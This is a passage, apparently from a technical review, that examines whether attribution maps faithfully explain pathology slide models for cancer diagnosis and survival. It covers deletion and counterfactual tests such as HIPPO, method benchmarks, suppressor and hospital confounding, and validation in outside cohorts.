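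In a second version of the test, researchers train the model again on shuffled labels. For a risk score, they could shuffle the survival times among the training patients. If pathologists then found as many poorly differentiated glands in this model's top tiles as in the real model's, the glands would not be evidence that the real model had learned anything about survival.

Most slide models have a fixed encoder, so researchers would normally randomise only the smaller network that combines the tiles. Even with random weights, that network tends to give similar values to tiles with similar embeddings. Its map could still separate tumour from muscle along clean borders, so clean borders are weak evidence that a map shows what the model used.

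Passing this test isn't enough either. Attention weights are computed directly from learned parameters, so randomising those parameters would change the weights, yet attention maps do badly in the next test.

### Deleting tiles

If a map marks the tiles that drove the score, removing those tiles should change the score more than removing others. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues use a version of this test called patch flipping. They rank a slide's tiles by their values on the map and divide them into 100 groups. They remove the highest-ranked group, run the model on the rest, and repeat until no tiles remain. Then they start again from the full slide and remove the lowest-ranked tiles first.

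Suppose a model's risk score is the plain average of its tiles' values, and a slide has four tiles with values 4, 2, 0 and −2. A faithful map ranks the tiles in that order.

| Tiles removed | Score, highest-ranked removed first | Score, lowest-ranked removed first | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | −1 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | −2 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 (replaced by zeros) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

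The gaps add up to 12, and dividing by the four steps gives 3. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues call this quantity the Symmetric Relevance Gain. A map that ranked the tiles backwards would get −3, and random rankings would average 0. The test doesn't require a pathologist or annotations.

It uses only the order of the tiles, though. A map with the values 0.97, 0.96, 0.95 and 0.94 would also get 3, although it doesn't show that the last tile lowers the risk. A good result therefore doesn't mean that a map's colours correctly separate tissue that raises the risk from tissue that lowers it.

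Other tests add tiles instead of removing them. *ReaMIL* (2026) measures how quickly a model's confidence rises as it receives more tiles and how few tiles are enough for a diagnosis, because tiles with high attention can be redundant or partly spurious.

### How the methods rank

In 2024, Hense and colleagues ran deletion tests on four sets of real slides, covering tumour detection, cancer subtypes and biomarkers. Their version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) did best throughout. Its lead was largest for transformer biomarker models, which compare tiles with one another before combining them.

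The same group's 2026 benchmark is much larger and includes survival. It covers 60 combinations of ten datasets, two encoders and three types of model. On each slide, the researchers ranked six methods and a random ordering from 1 (most faithful) to 7. Scoring one tile at a time had the best average rank, 1.8, followed by LRP at 2.1 and Integrated Gradients at 2.8. Gradient × Input, attention and squared gradients averaged between 4.4 and 5.9, and the statistical comparison grouped them with the random ordering. The group developed the LRP version itself, so it had no obvious reason to favour the simpler method that ranked slightly higher.

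No method was best in every case. Scoring single tiles was clearly the best method for models that predict a continuous quantity, LRP was best for transformers, and attention compared better with the other methods in classification than elsewhere. In one survival model, a transformer for clear cell kidney cancer with a C-index of 0.70, LRP had an average rank of 1.4, compared with 2.3 for the next-best method. On many slides the attention map was no more faithful than a random one, and in the published example it marked quite different structures than the two better methods did.

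These results weaken much of the evidence on what pathologists find in highlighted tissue, because several of the pathologists' reviews used attention maps. The pathologists may have described the highlighted tiles correctly, but those tiles were often not the ones that affected the score.

The ranking of methods also depends on the test. The contrastive method of Vu and colleagues did well at finding metastases but much less well on cancer subtypes. With the attention model CLAM, it scored only 0.204 on papillary kidney cancer, while Integrated Gradients scored 0.093, about the same as a random order (0.092). On squamous lung cancer, the contrastive method scored 0.603, Integrated Gradients 0.396 and a random order 0.200. A method can thus work well when the answer is a visible lump of tumour and fail when it is a subtler difference, which is probably more common in survival prediction.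 In the metastasis test, plain gradients did as well as Integrated Gradients, although squared gradients did poorly in the 2026 benchmark. Vu and colleagues designed their test together with their method, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

Chraki, Marza and colleagues (2026), in *CAR-MIL*, tried to fix attention during training instead of replacing it. They train a second set of attention weights to stay close to the first while moving the prediction away from the correct class. The tiles whose weights differ most between the two sets should then be the ones that matter to the prediction.

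The researchers tested this on sets of handwritten digits, where they knew which digits supported or contradicted the label. In two tasks, the new attention scored 84.6 and 89.7 out of 100 at identifying both kinds of evidence, against 61.5 and 53.1 for ordinary attention. But scoring single tiles in the ordinary model reached 78.5 and 87.7 without changing the training, so a better explanation method alone could provide most of the improvement.

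In a deletion test on breast cancer slides, the new model's confidence fell steadily as the researchers removed its top tiles, while the ordinary model's did not. The comparison differed in both the model and the kind of map. All the experiments tested classification, so it's unknown whether this kind of training would help a survival model.

### HIPPO and edited slides

Kaczmarzyk and colleagues used HIPPO to find the blue-square fault. HIPPO runs the model on counterfactual slides, versions of a slide with some tissue removed or added. It works on models that treat a slide as an unordered set of tiles, so it can delete tiles or copy them in from another patient.

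The user can choose the tiles in a region outlined by pathologists, such as all the tumour, or the 1% of tiles with the highest attention weights. HIPPO can also search for influential tiles. It removes each tile in turn, records the change in the score, drops the tile with the largest effect, and repeats the process.

The researchers first tested attention models that detect metastases in lymph nodes, using six encoders and 129 test slides, 49 of them with cancer. For each encoder they trained five models and examined the one that did best on the test slides. Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of the accuracies on slides with and without cancer.

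| Encoder | Balanced accuracy on the original slides | Correctly negative after removal of all tumour | Normal slides still called negative after one tumour tile was added |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNI | 1.00 | 73% | 41% |
| Virchow2 | 0.959 | 92% | 30% |
| Phikon | 0.955 | 86% | 0% |
| REMEDIS | 0.949 | 77%, large metastases only | 0% |
| CTransPath | 0.885 | 92% | 35% |
| RetCCL | 0.769 | 88% | 0% |

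With UNI, the model that had perfect accuracy still reported cancer on 27% of the slides after the researchers removed every tumour tile. When they also removed the tissue within 1,024 micrometres of the tumour, this fell to 12%. The model apparently used changes in the surrounding tissue as well as the tumour. A faithful map of this model would highlight tissue outside the tumour, and a pathologist might reasonably call the map wrong.

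The same model missed a single added tumour tile, 128 micrometres wide, on 33 of 80 normal slides. That test used one tile from one patient, so the percentages in the last column could differ for another tile. Still, the problem had not shown up in the model's results on the ordinary test slides.

The researchers also used HIPPO to explain an individual error. The CTransPath model had missed a metastasis on one slide, and its attention was concentrated on fat. Removing the fat corrected the prediction, which confirmed the cause that the attention map had only suggested. Adding this fat to the other cancerous slides turned only one to five correct predictions per encoder into errors.

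### Attention in outcome models

The team then trained two survival models on TCGA slides, one for breast cancer (C-index 0.667) and one for melanoma (0.557). They took the quarter of slides with the highest predicted risk and removed the 1% of tiles with the most attention. If those tiles had caused the high scores, removing them should have lowered the scores.

In 30 of 67 high-risk melanoma slides (45%) and 102 of 256 high-risk breast cancer slides (40%), the score rose instead, which means that the tiles with the highest attention had been lowering it. The mismatch was rarer among low-risk slides, at 10% for melanoma and 8% for breast cancer. A reader who took bright tiles on a high-risk slide to be dangerous tissue would have been wrong about the direction of their effect in roughly four in ten cases.

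HIPPO's search always found tiles that raised the scores of high-risk slides, which is not very surprising because the search selects tiles for that effect. The same caveat applies to a test on 38 brain tumour cases in which the model had missed a mutation in the gene IDH. Removing the 20% of tiles ranked highest by HIPPO's search corrected 76% of these errors, while removing the 20% ranked highest by attention corrected 16%.

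The brain tumour test does show that comparing two maps by eye can be misleading. HIPPO's tiles and the attention tiles overlapped by a median of 70%. On one slide the overlap was 89%, and the two maps would have looked almost the same to a pathologist. But removing HIPPO's tiles from that slide raised the predicted probability of a mutation from 0.24 to 0.93, while removing the attention tiles raised it only to 0.30.

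Kaczmarzyk and colleagues also used HIPPO to test a known prognostic feature, tumour-infiltrating lymphocytes. When they copied tiles containing these cells from low-risk slides into high-risk ones, the average predicted risk fell from 0.37 to 0.20 in breast cancer and from 0.60 to 0.25 in melanoma. Removing such tiles from low-risk slides raised the risk from 0.002 to 0.005 in breast cancer and from 0.064 to 0.126 in melanoma. Both results fit the usual link between lymphocytes and better survival, and neither depends on someone interpreting the colours of an attribution map.

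However, the removal effects are small in absolute terms, even though the risk more than doubled in breast cancer. The low-risk slides stayed far below the high-risk ones, so other tissue must also have kept their scores down. The drop after adding lymphocytes is also hard to interpret alone, because any tissue from a low-risk patient might lower the score. Adding the same number of lymphocyte-free tiles from the same slides would distinguish the effect of lymphocytes from that of other low-risk tissue.

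To imitate a melanoma treatment that multiplies a patient's own lymphocytes, the researchers also copied each patient's lymphocyte tiles 100 times, which lowered the predicted risk by 20.8%. They present the experiment as a way to generate hypotheses. But the melanoma model ranks patients barely better than chance (C-index 0.557), so we would learn little about melanoma even from a perfectly faithful explanation of the model.

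Like most maps of slide models, HIPPO can't show which cells within a tile had the effect. *SCALE* (2026) similarly argues that attention maps show where the evidence is concentrated but not which tissue features drive the decision.

### Are edited slides still realistic?

The standard objection to deletion tests is that the model may react to an unnatural image, such as a tile with a black square on it, rather than to the missing tissue. Jamshidi Idaji et al. and Kaczmarzyk et al. reply that removing whole tiles avoids this. Their argument is good for small edits, such as removing 1% of the tiles, but weaker for large ones. A model may accept a slide with very few tiles and still handle it badly, as the head and neck cancer model of Hense et al. did when it received one tile at a time. The early part of a deletion curve is therefore more trustworthy than the end, where only a few tiles remain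 and the model's input in the final step is zeros.

The replacement test of Vu and colleagues keeps the number of tiles constant but mixes tissue from several patients, with different staining. Another option is to remove the tiles from all the training slides and retrain, so that the model has seen edited slides before the test. But the retrained model may compensate by using other tissue, and the result then applies to that model instead of the original.

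Kaczmarzyk and colleagues accept that some of their edited slides may be biologically implausible. That matters little for studying the model's behaviour, since its response to an implausible slide is still real, but it matters more for drawing conclusions about patients, whose tumours can't lose all their stroma while everything else stays the same.

### When the methods disagree

Researchers might feel safe trusting a map if several methods marked the same tissue. da Silva (2026), in *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology*, compared methods on three networks that classify small images of lymph node tissue. The methods included Grad-CAM and its refinement Grad-CAM++, SHAP (an approximation of Shapley values) and two versions of LIME, which masks parts of an image many times and fits a simple linear model to the changes in the prediction.

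The best method depended on the criterion, though the gaps were modest. Grad-CAM++ overlapped most with pathologists' outlines of the tumour (IoU 0.52 for the best network, against 0.46 for SHAP). SHAP was the most faithful to the network's behaviour in a deletion test. When its top pixels were deleted, the predicted probability fell by 0.61 on average, against 0.57 for Grad-CAM++. da Silva's deletion test replaced pixels with the image's average colour, so the objection about unnatural images applies more to it than to removing whole tiles.

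da Silva also measured how far the maps overlapped with each other, using the Dice coefficient, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. Pairs of methods scored between 0.52 and 0.71. The paper treats the higher values as a sign that Grad-CAM++, SHAP and one version of LIME converge on the tissue that matters, and proposes that clinics trust regions marked by at least two of them.

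This agreement may be weaker than it appears. The most similar pair of maps had a Dice coefficient of 0.71, equivalent to an IoU of about 0.55, so they shared only a little over half of the area that either one marked. Two maps that each cover 40% of an image would have a Dice coefficient of about 0.4 if placed at random. Methods can also agree for the wrong reason, such as both favouring dark, crowded nuclei. These networks also had an easy task, because the tumour is both the correct answer and the most conspicuous tissue in the image. Nobody can outline the "right" region for a survival score in the same way.

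da Silva's further argument is that the networks must be using relevant tissue because the more accurate ones had maps closer to the pathologists' outlines (correlation 0.81). The correlation rests on 15 combinations of method and network, but there were only three networks, so it is thin support for a general rule.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

A better method may not end the disagreement. In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved a limit on methods that satisfy completeness and treat sums of models consistently, as Integrated Gradients and Shapley values do. For reasonably flexible kinds of model, including neural networks, using only these attributions to predict how the model will respond to a change in its input is, in some cases, no better than random guessing.

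An Integrated Gradients attribution can be correct without showing whether more of a feature would raise or lower the risk score. Suppose two models each take the amount of necrosis as their only input, the baseline is 0 and the slide has 2 units. Model A's score rises steadily from 0 at the baseline to 1 at 2 units. Model B's score rises from 0 at the baseline to 2 at 1 unit, then falls to 1 at 2 units. Integrated Gradients gives necrosis an attribution of +1 in both models, because the attribution has to equal the change in score from the baseline. But a little more necrosis would raise model A's score and lower model B's.

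The theorem concerns what can happen across a flexible family of models, so it doesn't show that maps are always wrong. Someone who knows that a model is simple, such as a weighted sum, can safely infer much more from its attributions. The theorem doesn't cover attention and Grad-CAM because they aren't complete, but that is no reason to prefer them, since they have no comparable guarantee.

It also doesn't apply to direct experiments. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that once a question is concrete, running the model repeatedly on changed inputs can answer it better than a complicated attribution method. In HIPPO's lymphocyte experiment, for example, the researchers tested whether lymphocytes lower this model's risk score by changing the lymphocytes and reading off the score.

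### Training the same model again

A map may correctly show what a model used, even if training from different random initial weights would have produced a different model. To check this, researchers train the same architecture on the same patients several times, changing only the random initial weights. They compare the resulting maps on the same slides, for example by correlating the tiles' ranks, and ask pathologists whether the top-ranked tiles contain the same features.

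Attention can differ widely in how well it locates the tumour, both between models and between training runs, even when slide classification is almost perfect. Chraki and colleagues trained several kinds of model three times each on lymph node slides and measured how well attention picked out the tumour tiles, on a scale where 100 is perfect. One model, DSMIL, classified slides with an AUROC of 98.9 (standard deviation 1.1 between runs), but its score for locating the tumour averaged 80.6 (standard deviation 11.2). A transformer model had an AUROC of 99.9 and a locating score of only 28.2.

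Maps that differ between training runs may each describe their own model correctly, because two models can reach the same accuracy by using different tissue. The variation matters when researchers use the maps to draw conclusions about the disease, because a feature that appears in one run out of five is a weak prognostic candidate. HIPPO's results have the same limit, since for metastasis detection the researchers examined only the best of the five models for each encoder.

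### Models with readable contributions

Some researchers avoid the problem by building models in which each tile's contribution can be read directly from the calculation, such as additive models, which sum tile scores. The loss in accuracy seems small on most tasks. In the comparison by Chraki and colleagues, the additive model had a lower AUROC than ordinary attention for subtypes of lung cancer (94.6 against 97.6) and breast cancer (93.7 against 95.3). It nearly matched ordinary attention in predicting a mutation in lung cancer (73.3 against 74.0) and in finding metastases (98.2 against 98.7). All these gaps are about the size of the variation between training runs or smaller. The loss was larger on sets of digits like those Hense and colleagues used (81.0 against 85.7).

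Exact contributions can also be less informative than other scores. On those digits, the additive model's tile scores identified the relevant evidence less well than single-tile scoring of the ordinary attention model did (67.6 versus 78.5). The additive scores describe their model exactly, but that model had learned the task less well.

Prototype models explain a slide by comparing its tissue with a short list of typical examples. In *Prototype-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Whole Slide Image Classification*, Sun, van Midden and colleagues (2025) report accuracy comparable to that of leading models on two pathology datasets. Their design also lets a person intervene in the model's reasoning.

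For survival, the most detailed example is *DPsurv* (Xing, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The model sorts each slide's tiles into components, such as dense tumour or necrosis, using prototypes learned from all the training slides. It then predicts a survival curve for each component, with a measure of uncertainty, and averages the curves, weighted by each component's share of the tissue. If 30% of a slide belongs to a component with a 40% chance of surviving five years, and the other 70% to one with an 80% chance, the patient's predicted chance is 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 80% = 68%. Each component's contribution is part of the prediction, so it needs no separate explanation.

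This design improved accuracy. Across five TCGA cancers, its average C-index was 0.704, against 0.639 for ordinary attention pooling and 0.674 for the best competitor, all with the same encoder. In individual cancers, the advantage over the best competitor was often smaller than the variation between test folds, and the study included no patients from outside TCGA. The gain came from the whole design, since the C-index fell to 0.538 in a version that didn't weight the components by their share of the tissue.

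Two pathologists labelled the prototypes without knowing the model's assignments, and Xing and colleagues report strong agreement between the labels and the model's groups. That supports the names of the components, but the coloured risk maps need more care because the software rescales the risks on every slide, giving the most dangerous component 1 and the least dangerous 0. If one patient's three components have predicted survival times of 12, 24 and 48 months, and another's have 60, 120 and 240 months, both patients get the values 1, 0.5 and 0, because the scale uses the logarithm of time. Their maps would have the same colours, although the second patient's predicted times are five times as long.

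The maps also don't account for how much tissue each component covers, so a tiny component can be the brightest on the slide while barely affecting the prediction. Like the prototypes in Krishnamoorthy and Pal's kidney study, the components are probably too coarse to isolate an invaded vessel. The contributions are exact only for the kinds of tissue that the model distinguishes.

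## When is a faithful map still wrong about the disease?

An attribution map that shows exactly which tissue drove a risk score can still mislead a reader about the cancer, because a model learns whatever improves its predictions on the training slides, including differences between laboratories. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) distinguishes a feature's influence on a model from its statistical relation to the outcome. A faithful map is evidence only of influence, and a feature can strongly influence a model without being statistically related to the outcome.

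### A staining difference that looks protective

Suppose a model measures the darkness of the tumour nuclei (x₁) and of the muscle (x₂) on each slide. The nuclei are darker in dangerous tumours, an effect we call the tissue signal s. They are also darker when the laboratory stains the slide more strongly, but the staining strength d is unrelated to survival. Muscle darkness depends only on the staining. So x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, and the best possible risk score is x₁ − x₂, which removes the staining and leaves s.

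Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable. It is unrelated to the outcome, but it improves the prediction by cancelling noise in another measurement.

For a patient with s = 1 and d = 2, the inputs are 3 and 2 and the score is 1. The gradients are 1 and −1 everywhere, so Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero attributes +3 to the nuclei and −2 to the muscle, which makes muscle appear protective on the map.

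| Patient | Tissue signal | Staining | Score | Nuclei and muscle, baseline (0, 0) | Nuclei and muscle, baseline (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 | +3 and −2 | +2 and −1 |
| B | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | +1.5 and −0.5 | +0.5 and +0.5 |
| C | −1 | 2 | −1 | +1 and −2 | 0 and −1 |

Patients A and B have equally dangerous tumours and the same score, but their maps differ because one slide took up more stain. Patient C has a favourable tumour, yet the map from the zero baseline marks the nuclei as raising the risk and attributes the low score entirely to the muscle. Changing the baseline to a slide with average staining (1, 1) doesn't solve the problem, because muscle then looks protective on the dark slides and harmful on the pale one.

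In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023), Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues analysed a more general version with random noise. They showed that Integrated Gradients gives the suppressor a non-zero attribution unless the baseline has the same value as the input. LIME and the most common form of Shapley values have the same problem.

Looking only at the strongest attributions doesn't help either, because a suppressor can have a larger weight than the feature that carries all the information. The suppressor's best weight is −c × σ₁/σ₂ times the informative feature's weight, where c is the correlation between the noise in the two features, and σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of that noise in the informative feature and the suppressor. If c is 0.9 and σ₁ is three times σ₂, the suppressor's weight is 2.7 times as large as the informative feature's.

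Deletion tests don't catch the problem, because the model does depend on the muscle. It uses the muscle measurement to make its score independent of the staining. If we set that measurement to zero, patient A's score rises from 1 to 3, and staining differences between patients affect the ranking again. But if the laboratory had stained patient A's slide more strongly, both measurements would have risen by the same amount and the score would still be 1. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar example to question what it means for a model to "use" a feature.

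A pathologist could wrongly conclude from the map that muscle protects patients, or that the model is faulty because it responds to something that has no bearing on the cancer, even though its predictions are perfect. In an everyday example from Haufe and colleagues, a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. A good model may still need age, because blood pressure normally rises with it. A doctor who knew that age was irrelevant to the disease might reject the model for using age, even though that made it accurate.

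Choosing a model with readable contributions doesn't avoid this problem. The model x₁ − x₂ has it, even though it is about as readable as a model can be and its contributions are exact.

One remedy is to look at many patients instead of one slide. The Pattern method, which both papers describe, does this by calculating the covariance between each measurement and the model's score. In the example, the muscle measurement varies only with the staining and the score varies only with the tissue signal, so their covariance is zero and the muscle gets no importance. Haufe and colleagues report that newer versions for nonlinear models, PatternGAM and PatternLocal, have also done better than other methods in benchmarks.

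The proofs concern small artificial problems, so we can't infer from them how often histology models contain suppressors. Wilming and colleagues also don't expect real suppressors to be completely unrelated to the outcome. But staining varies between slides, and normal tissue is a convenient reference for correcting it. In the prostate study by Grisi and colleagues, muscle and fibrous tissue raised the risk score. The cause could have been biology or a staining correction, and a map of the slide wouldn't show which.

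### The hospital in the slide

A confounder, unlike a suppressor, does predict the outcome in the training data, but for a reason outside the tissue feature itself. Suppose hospital A treats many advanced cancers and 60 of its 100 patients die within five years, while 20 of 100 die at hospital B. Hospital A's slides are also slightly darker. A model that detected only the darkness would have an AUROC of 0.71, but it couldn't rank two patients from the same hospital. Its map might still highlight the tumour, because extra stain shows most clearly where nuclei are crowded.

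Real slides contain enough information to identify the hospital they came from. Howard, Dolezal and colleagues trained networks to recognise which hospital had submitted a slide to TCGA (*The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, 2021). The AUROC ranged from 0.964 to 0.998 across six cancers, and still averaged more than 0.85 after standard colour correction. A network given only the patients' clinical information averaged 0.623, so the slides contained information about the hospital that the clinical data did not.

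Tumour stage also differed between hospitals in all six cancers studied. The share of patients without progression after three years differed between hospitals in all but lung and colorectal adenocarcinoma. A survival model trained on TCGA could therefore gain accuracy by recognising which hospital a slide came from.

To measure the gain, Howard and colleagues trained models twice, once with ordinary cross-validation, where slides from one hospital can appear in both the training and the test set, and once with each hospital's slides kept together in one set or the other. Of 56 properties that were predictable under ordinary cross-validation, 51 became harder to predict in the stricter version and 20 could no longer be detected. For progression within three years, the AUROC fell from 0.589 to 0.485 (no better than chance) in squamous lung cancer and from 0.614 to 0.548 in head and neck cancer.

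Grade held up much better, with no loss in head and neck cancer and little in kidney cancer. That is encouraging for maps that highlight poorly differentiated tumour, since a model can learn this feature without relying on the hospital's staining, but it doesn't show that a given survival model did so.

In the same study, the University of Chicago was the only hospital in the breast cancer collection where most patients had African ancestry. When its slides appeared in both sets, models wrongly assigned African ancestry to its patients of European ancestry more often than under the stricter test. Differences between hospitals could also have contributed to the racial difference in colorectal risk scores that Reitsam and colleagues found, although their model came from a German region and could not have learned these particular associations.

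Newer encoders haven't removed the problem.

- *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten of them and found that their embeddings identified the medical centre more accurately than the type of tissue or cancer.
- A later evaluation of 20 encoders, which *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) summarises, gave robustness scores between 0.463 and 0.877, with none fully robust. Encoders trained on more data tended to do better.
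- According to *Biased data, biased AI*, the features of a network trained on everyday objects identified the submitting hospital of TCGA slides with 70% accuracy. For a network trained to tell cancer types apart on TCGA slides, the figure was over 86%.

The last result may be partly due to how TCGA labels its slides. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) points out that each site code stands for one hospital and one cancer type, so a network that learns cancer types can easily learn hospitals too.

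Information about the hospital in an embedding does no harm if the final model ignores it. Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, tested whether the model does ignore it. They built training sets from two hospitals in which the link between hospital and diagnosis grew from none to complete in five steps, while the test set always had no link. For most encoders and datasets, accuracy fell as the link strengthened, whereas a model that relied only on the disease would have done equally well at every step.

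The encoders differed a lot. CONCH had an average balanced accuracy of 88.8% over the five steps when separating two types of breast cancer with an ordinary attention model, while UNI2 had 67.2% (chance is 50%). Three of the colorectal studies in which pathologists reviewed highlighted tiles used encoders from the UNI2 family. The experiment covered four classification tasks and no survival model, so it shows a risk for those studies but does not establish that they contain errors.

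ComBat, a standard statistical method for removing differences between hospitals after the fact, lowered the combined measure of accuracy and robustness in 34 of 48 set-ups. It nearly always did harm in the breast cancer data, probably because it also removed some of the disease signal. *Contrastive fine-tuning* instead trains the encoder further on tiles of the same tissue in several stains and from several scanners, so that its embeddings depend less on stain and scanner.

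The scanner can affect a model's results even when the tissue and staining are identical. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues, 2025) found that encoders still suffer from scanner bias. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a study of sarcomas and similar tumours, used 112 cases stained at one hospital and scanned on three machines. Classifiers based on four of the encoders were less accurate when the training and test slides came from different scanners, while the accuracy of those based on TITAN and UNI-v2 held steady. The effect is not always large. In *Deep Learning Predicts EGFR Mutation Status from Histology Images*, a lung cancer model gave the same answer on five of six scanners in 90.4% of cases.

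### Stage, sampling and features that occur together

Confounding can also come from the disease itself. Large tumours are more likely to be necrotic because they often outgrow their blood supply. Suppose 60 of 100 patients with large tumours have necrosis, compared with 20 of 100 patients with small ones. Half of the patients with large tumours die, as do a fifth of those with small tumours, whether or not they have necrosis. Then 34 of the 80 patients with necrosis die (42.5%), compared with 36 of the 120 without it (30%). Necrosis predicts death in this group, although it adds nothing once we know the tumour's size.

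A slide model may rely on a stand-in for tumour size because it can't measure size directly. Its attention weights add up to 1, so the average embedding doesn't record how many tiles went into it. Necrosis is more common in larger tumours, so the model can use it instead. The resulting map would be faithful and would highlight a known prognostic feature, but the patients' risk would come from the size of the tumour. Stage creates the same problem for invaded fat, abundant stroma and anything else that becomes more common as a tumour grows.

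If two features always appear together, no amount of training data will show which one matters. Dawood, Branson and colleagues found strong dependencies between molecular markers and clinical features across several cancers (*Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*). These prevent models from isolating a single marker, and accuracy varied substantially with the status of the related markers. They studied the prediction of molecular markers, but survival is an even less specific target, since almost every unfavourable feature is related to it.

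The choice of tissue can be another source of error. A tumour 5 centimetres across would yield 12,500 sections of 4 micrometres each, and the model usually processes only one or a few. The block is often chosen because it shows the deepest invasion or the highest grade. Contact between tumour and fat can appear on the slide only if the block includes the invading edge, so a hospital that samples the edge more thoroughly will seem to have more patients with the feature.

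Patient selection can also mislead a model. *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*, the protocol for a prostate biopsy study, describes cohorts that sampled patients in different ways and used different scanners. Some scanners are therefore associated with higher grades, and a model could learn to treat the look of a scanner's images as a sign of grade. If the test data have the same pattern, the model will seem more accurate than it is.

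### One label for thousands of tiles

In a study of lymph node metastases, a pathologist can outline the tumour, and a map can be checked against that outline tile by tile. A survival study allows no such check, because the label records only that a patient died after 14 months, and nobody observed which of the 24,000 tiles on the slide contributed to the death. Höhn, Krieghoff-Henning and colleagues (2023) write in *Colorectal cancer risk stratification on histological slides based on survival curves* that it is unknown which tile features carry information about survival, if any do. They chose attention pooling because the relevant feature might be in one tile, a few or all of them.

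Suppose that in every patient of a cohort, the share of necrotic tiles equals the share of poorly differentiated tiles. A model that scores patients by the first share and a model that scores them by the second would give every patient the same score and have the same C-index, but their maps would highlight different tissue. Each map would be faithful to its own model, but the cohort's outcomes could not show which tissue was dangerous. Showing that would require patients who have one feature without the other.

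The survival label also reflects much that isn't in the tissue. Höhn and colleagues point out that survival depends on age, other illnesses and chance. Most patients with locally advanced colorectal cancer also receive chemotherapy, so tissue associated with early death could mark an aggressive tumour or one that resists the drugs. If a study records death from any cause, a death from heart disease is treated the same as a death from the cancer, and training raises the score of whatever tissue the patient had.

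Haufe and colleagues recommend testing explanation methods on artificial data, where researchers know which features are related to the target. The sets of handwritten digits in the previous section are an example. Such tests can expose a bad method, but they can't confirm that a map of a real tumour is right, because the tumour has only one label.

### A score that loses accuracy away from home

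A model's rule may also hold only in the population the model was trained on. Höhn and colleagues trained models on 2,205 colorectal cancer patients from southwestern Germany and tested them on 545 others from the same cohort, 1,340 Australians, 610 TCGA patients and 371 patients from Graz in Austria. The table compares the C-index of an average of eight models, each with a different encoder, with that of a simple model based on age and stage. The researchers counted stage IIb and III cancers as high-risk and earlier ones as low-risk.

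| Patients and model | Home cohort | Australia | TCGA | Graz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk, image model | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| High-risk, age and stage | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Low-risk, image model | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Low-risk, age and stage | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.64 |

Part of the decline is unrelated to the images, because outcomes among high-risk patients in Graz were harder to predict for the clinical model too. Its margin over chance fell from 0.25 to 0.15, but the image model's fell further, from 0.19 to 0.05. Among low-risk patients, the clinical model's performance held steady, while the image model's dropped almost to chance in two cohorts. The TCGA figures are the least certain, because 65% of the high-risk patients and 80% of the low-risk patients there left the study within five years.

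Encoders pretrained on large histology collections did not generalise significantly better than one pretrained on ordinary photographs, and some models that did well in two outside cohorts did badly in the third. Höhn and colleagues note that Graz used a different make of scanner from the other three cohorts.

A map made with this model for a patient in Graz could faithfully show which tissue raised the risk score, even though the score ranks high-risk patients there only slightly better than chance. This could be because the tissue is linked to early death in southwestern Germany but not in Graz. Or the tissue may be equally dangerous in both places, but the model fails to recognise it in slides from another scanner.

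Pathologists can help separate these explanations by scoring the feature by eye in the new cohort. Contact between tumour and fat has proved prognostic in this kind of test in several countries, so a feature can remain prognostic in a new cohort even when the risk score that drew attention to it does not. An easier first step is to check the score's C-index in the cohort where the map will be read.

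### Measuring the highlighted tissue another way

The best reply to these objections is to examine the highlighted tissue with a method that doesn't depend on the model or on a pathologist's expectations. *AI-enabled virtual spatial proteomics from histopathology for interpretable biomarker discovery* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to do this on a large scale in lung cancer. The study applied Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline to a risk model and compared protein levels in the top and bottom 1% of tiles, about 26,500 in each group.

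The results fit what pathologists know. The top tiles showed poor differentiation, necrosis and invaded vessels, and had higher levels of the cell-division marker Ki-67. The bottom tiles showed well-differentiated tumour and many lymphocytes, and had higher levels of immune proteins such as CD3e and CD8. All reported differences had p-values below 0.001.

But a second network, HEX, had predicted the protein levels from the same H&E slides, and the risk model had received those predictions as part of its input. HEX assigns high levels of immune proteins to a tile full of lymphocytes because of how the tile looks. The comparison therefore mostly describes the tiles' appearance in terms of proteins. It is useful for naming what the model responded to, but it isn't a separate measurement of the tissue.

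HEX itself is quite accurate. It was trained on ten lung tumours with 40 proteins measured on the same section as the H&E stain. In 264 tumour samples from other patients, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.74 with real measurements. When checked against ordinary antibody stains on three tumours, the correlation was 0.61 for Ki-67 and 0.48 for CD31, a blood-vessel marker that was also higher in the top tiles.

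The tile comparison has other weaknesses. The tiles came from the cohort used to train the risk model, and p-values based on 53,000 tiles are weak evidence of differences between a few hundred patients. The software also rescaled each slide's attributions from 0 for the lowest tile to 1 for the highest. If the researchers pooled these rescaled values, a tile that raised the risk slightly could count as "low-risk" because other tiles on its slide raised it more.

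The study's strongest evidence comes from a different step, in which Li and colleagues counted tiles with high levels of two proteins at once. Patients with many tiles high in both CD3e and a marker of tumour cells, which suggests T cells among the cancer cells, had better outcomes (hazard ratio 0.58). Patients with many tiles high in either of two other pairs, which suggest dividing tumour cells and stem-like tumour cells, had worse outcomes (1.64 and 1.56). They repeated the analysis with real protein measurements in a separate group of patients at Stanford and found the same pattern for all three pairs.

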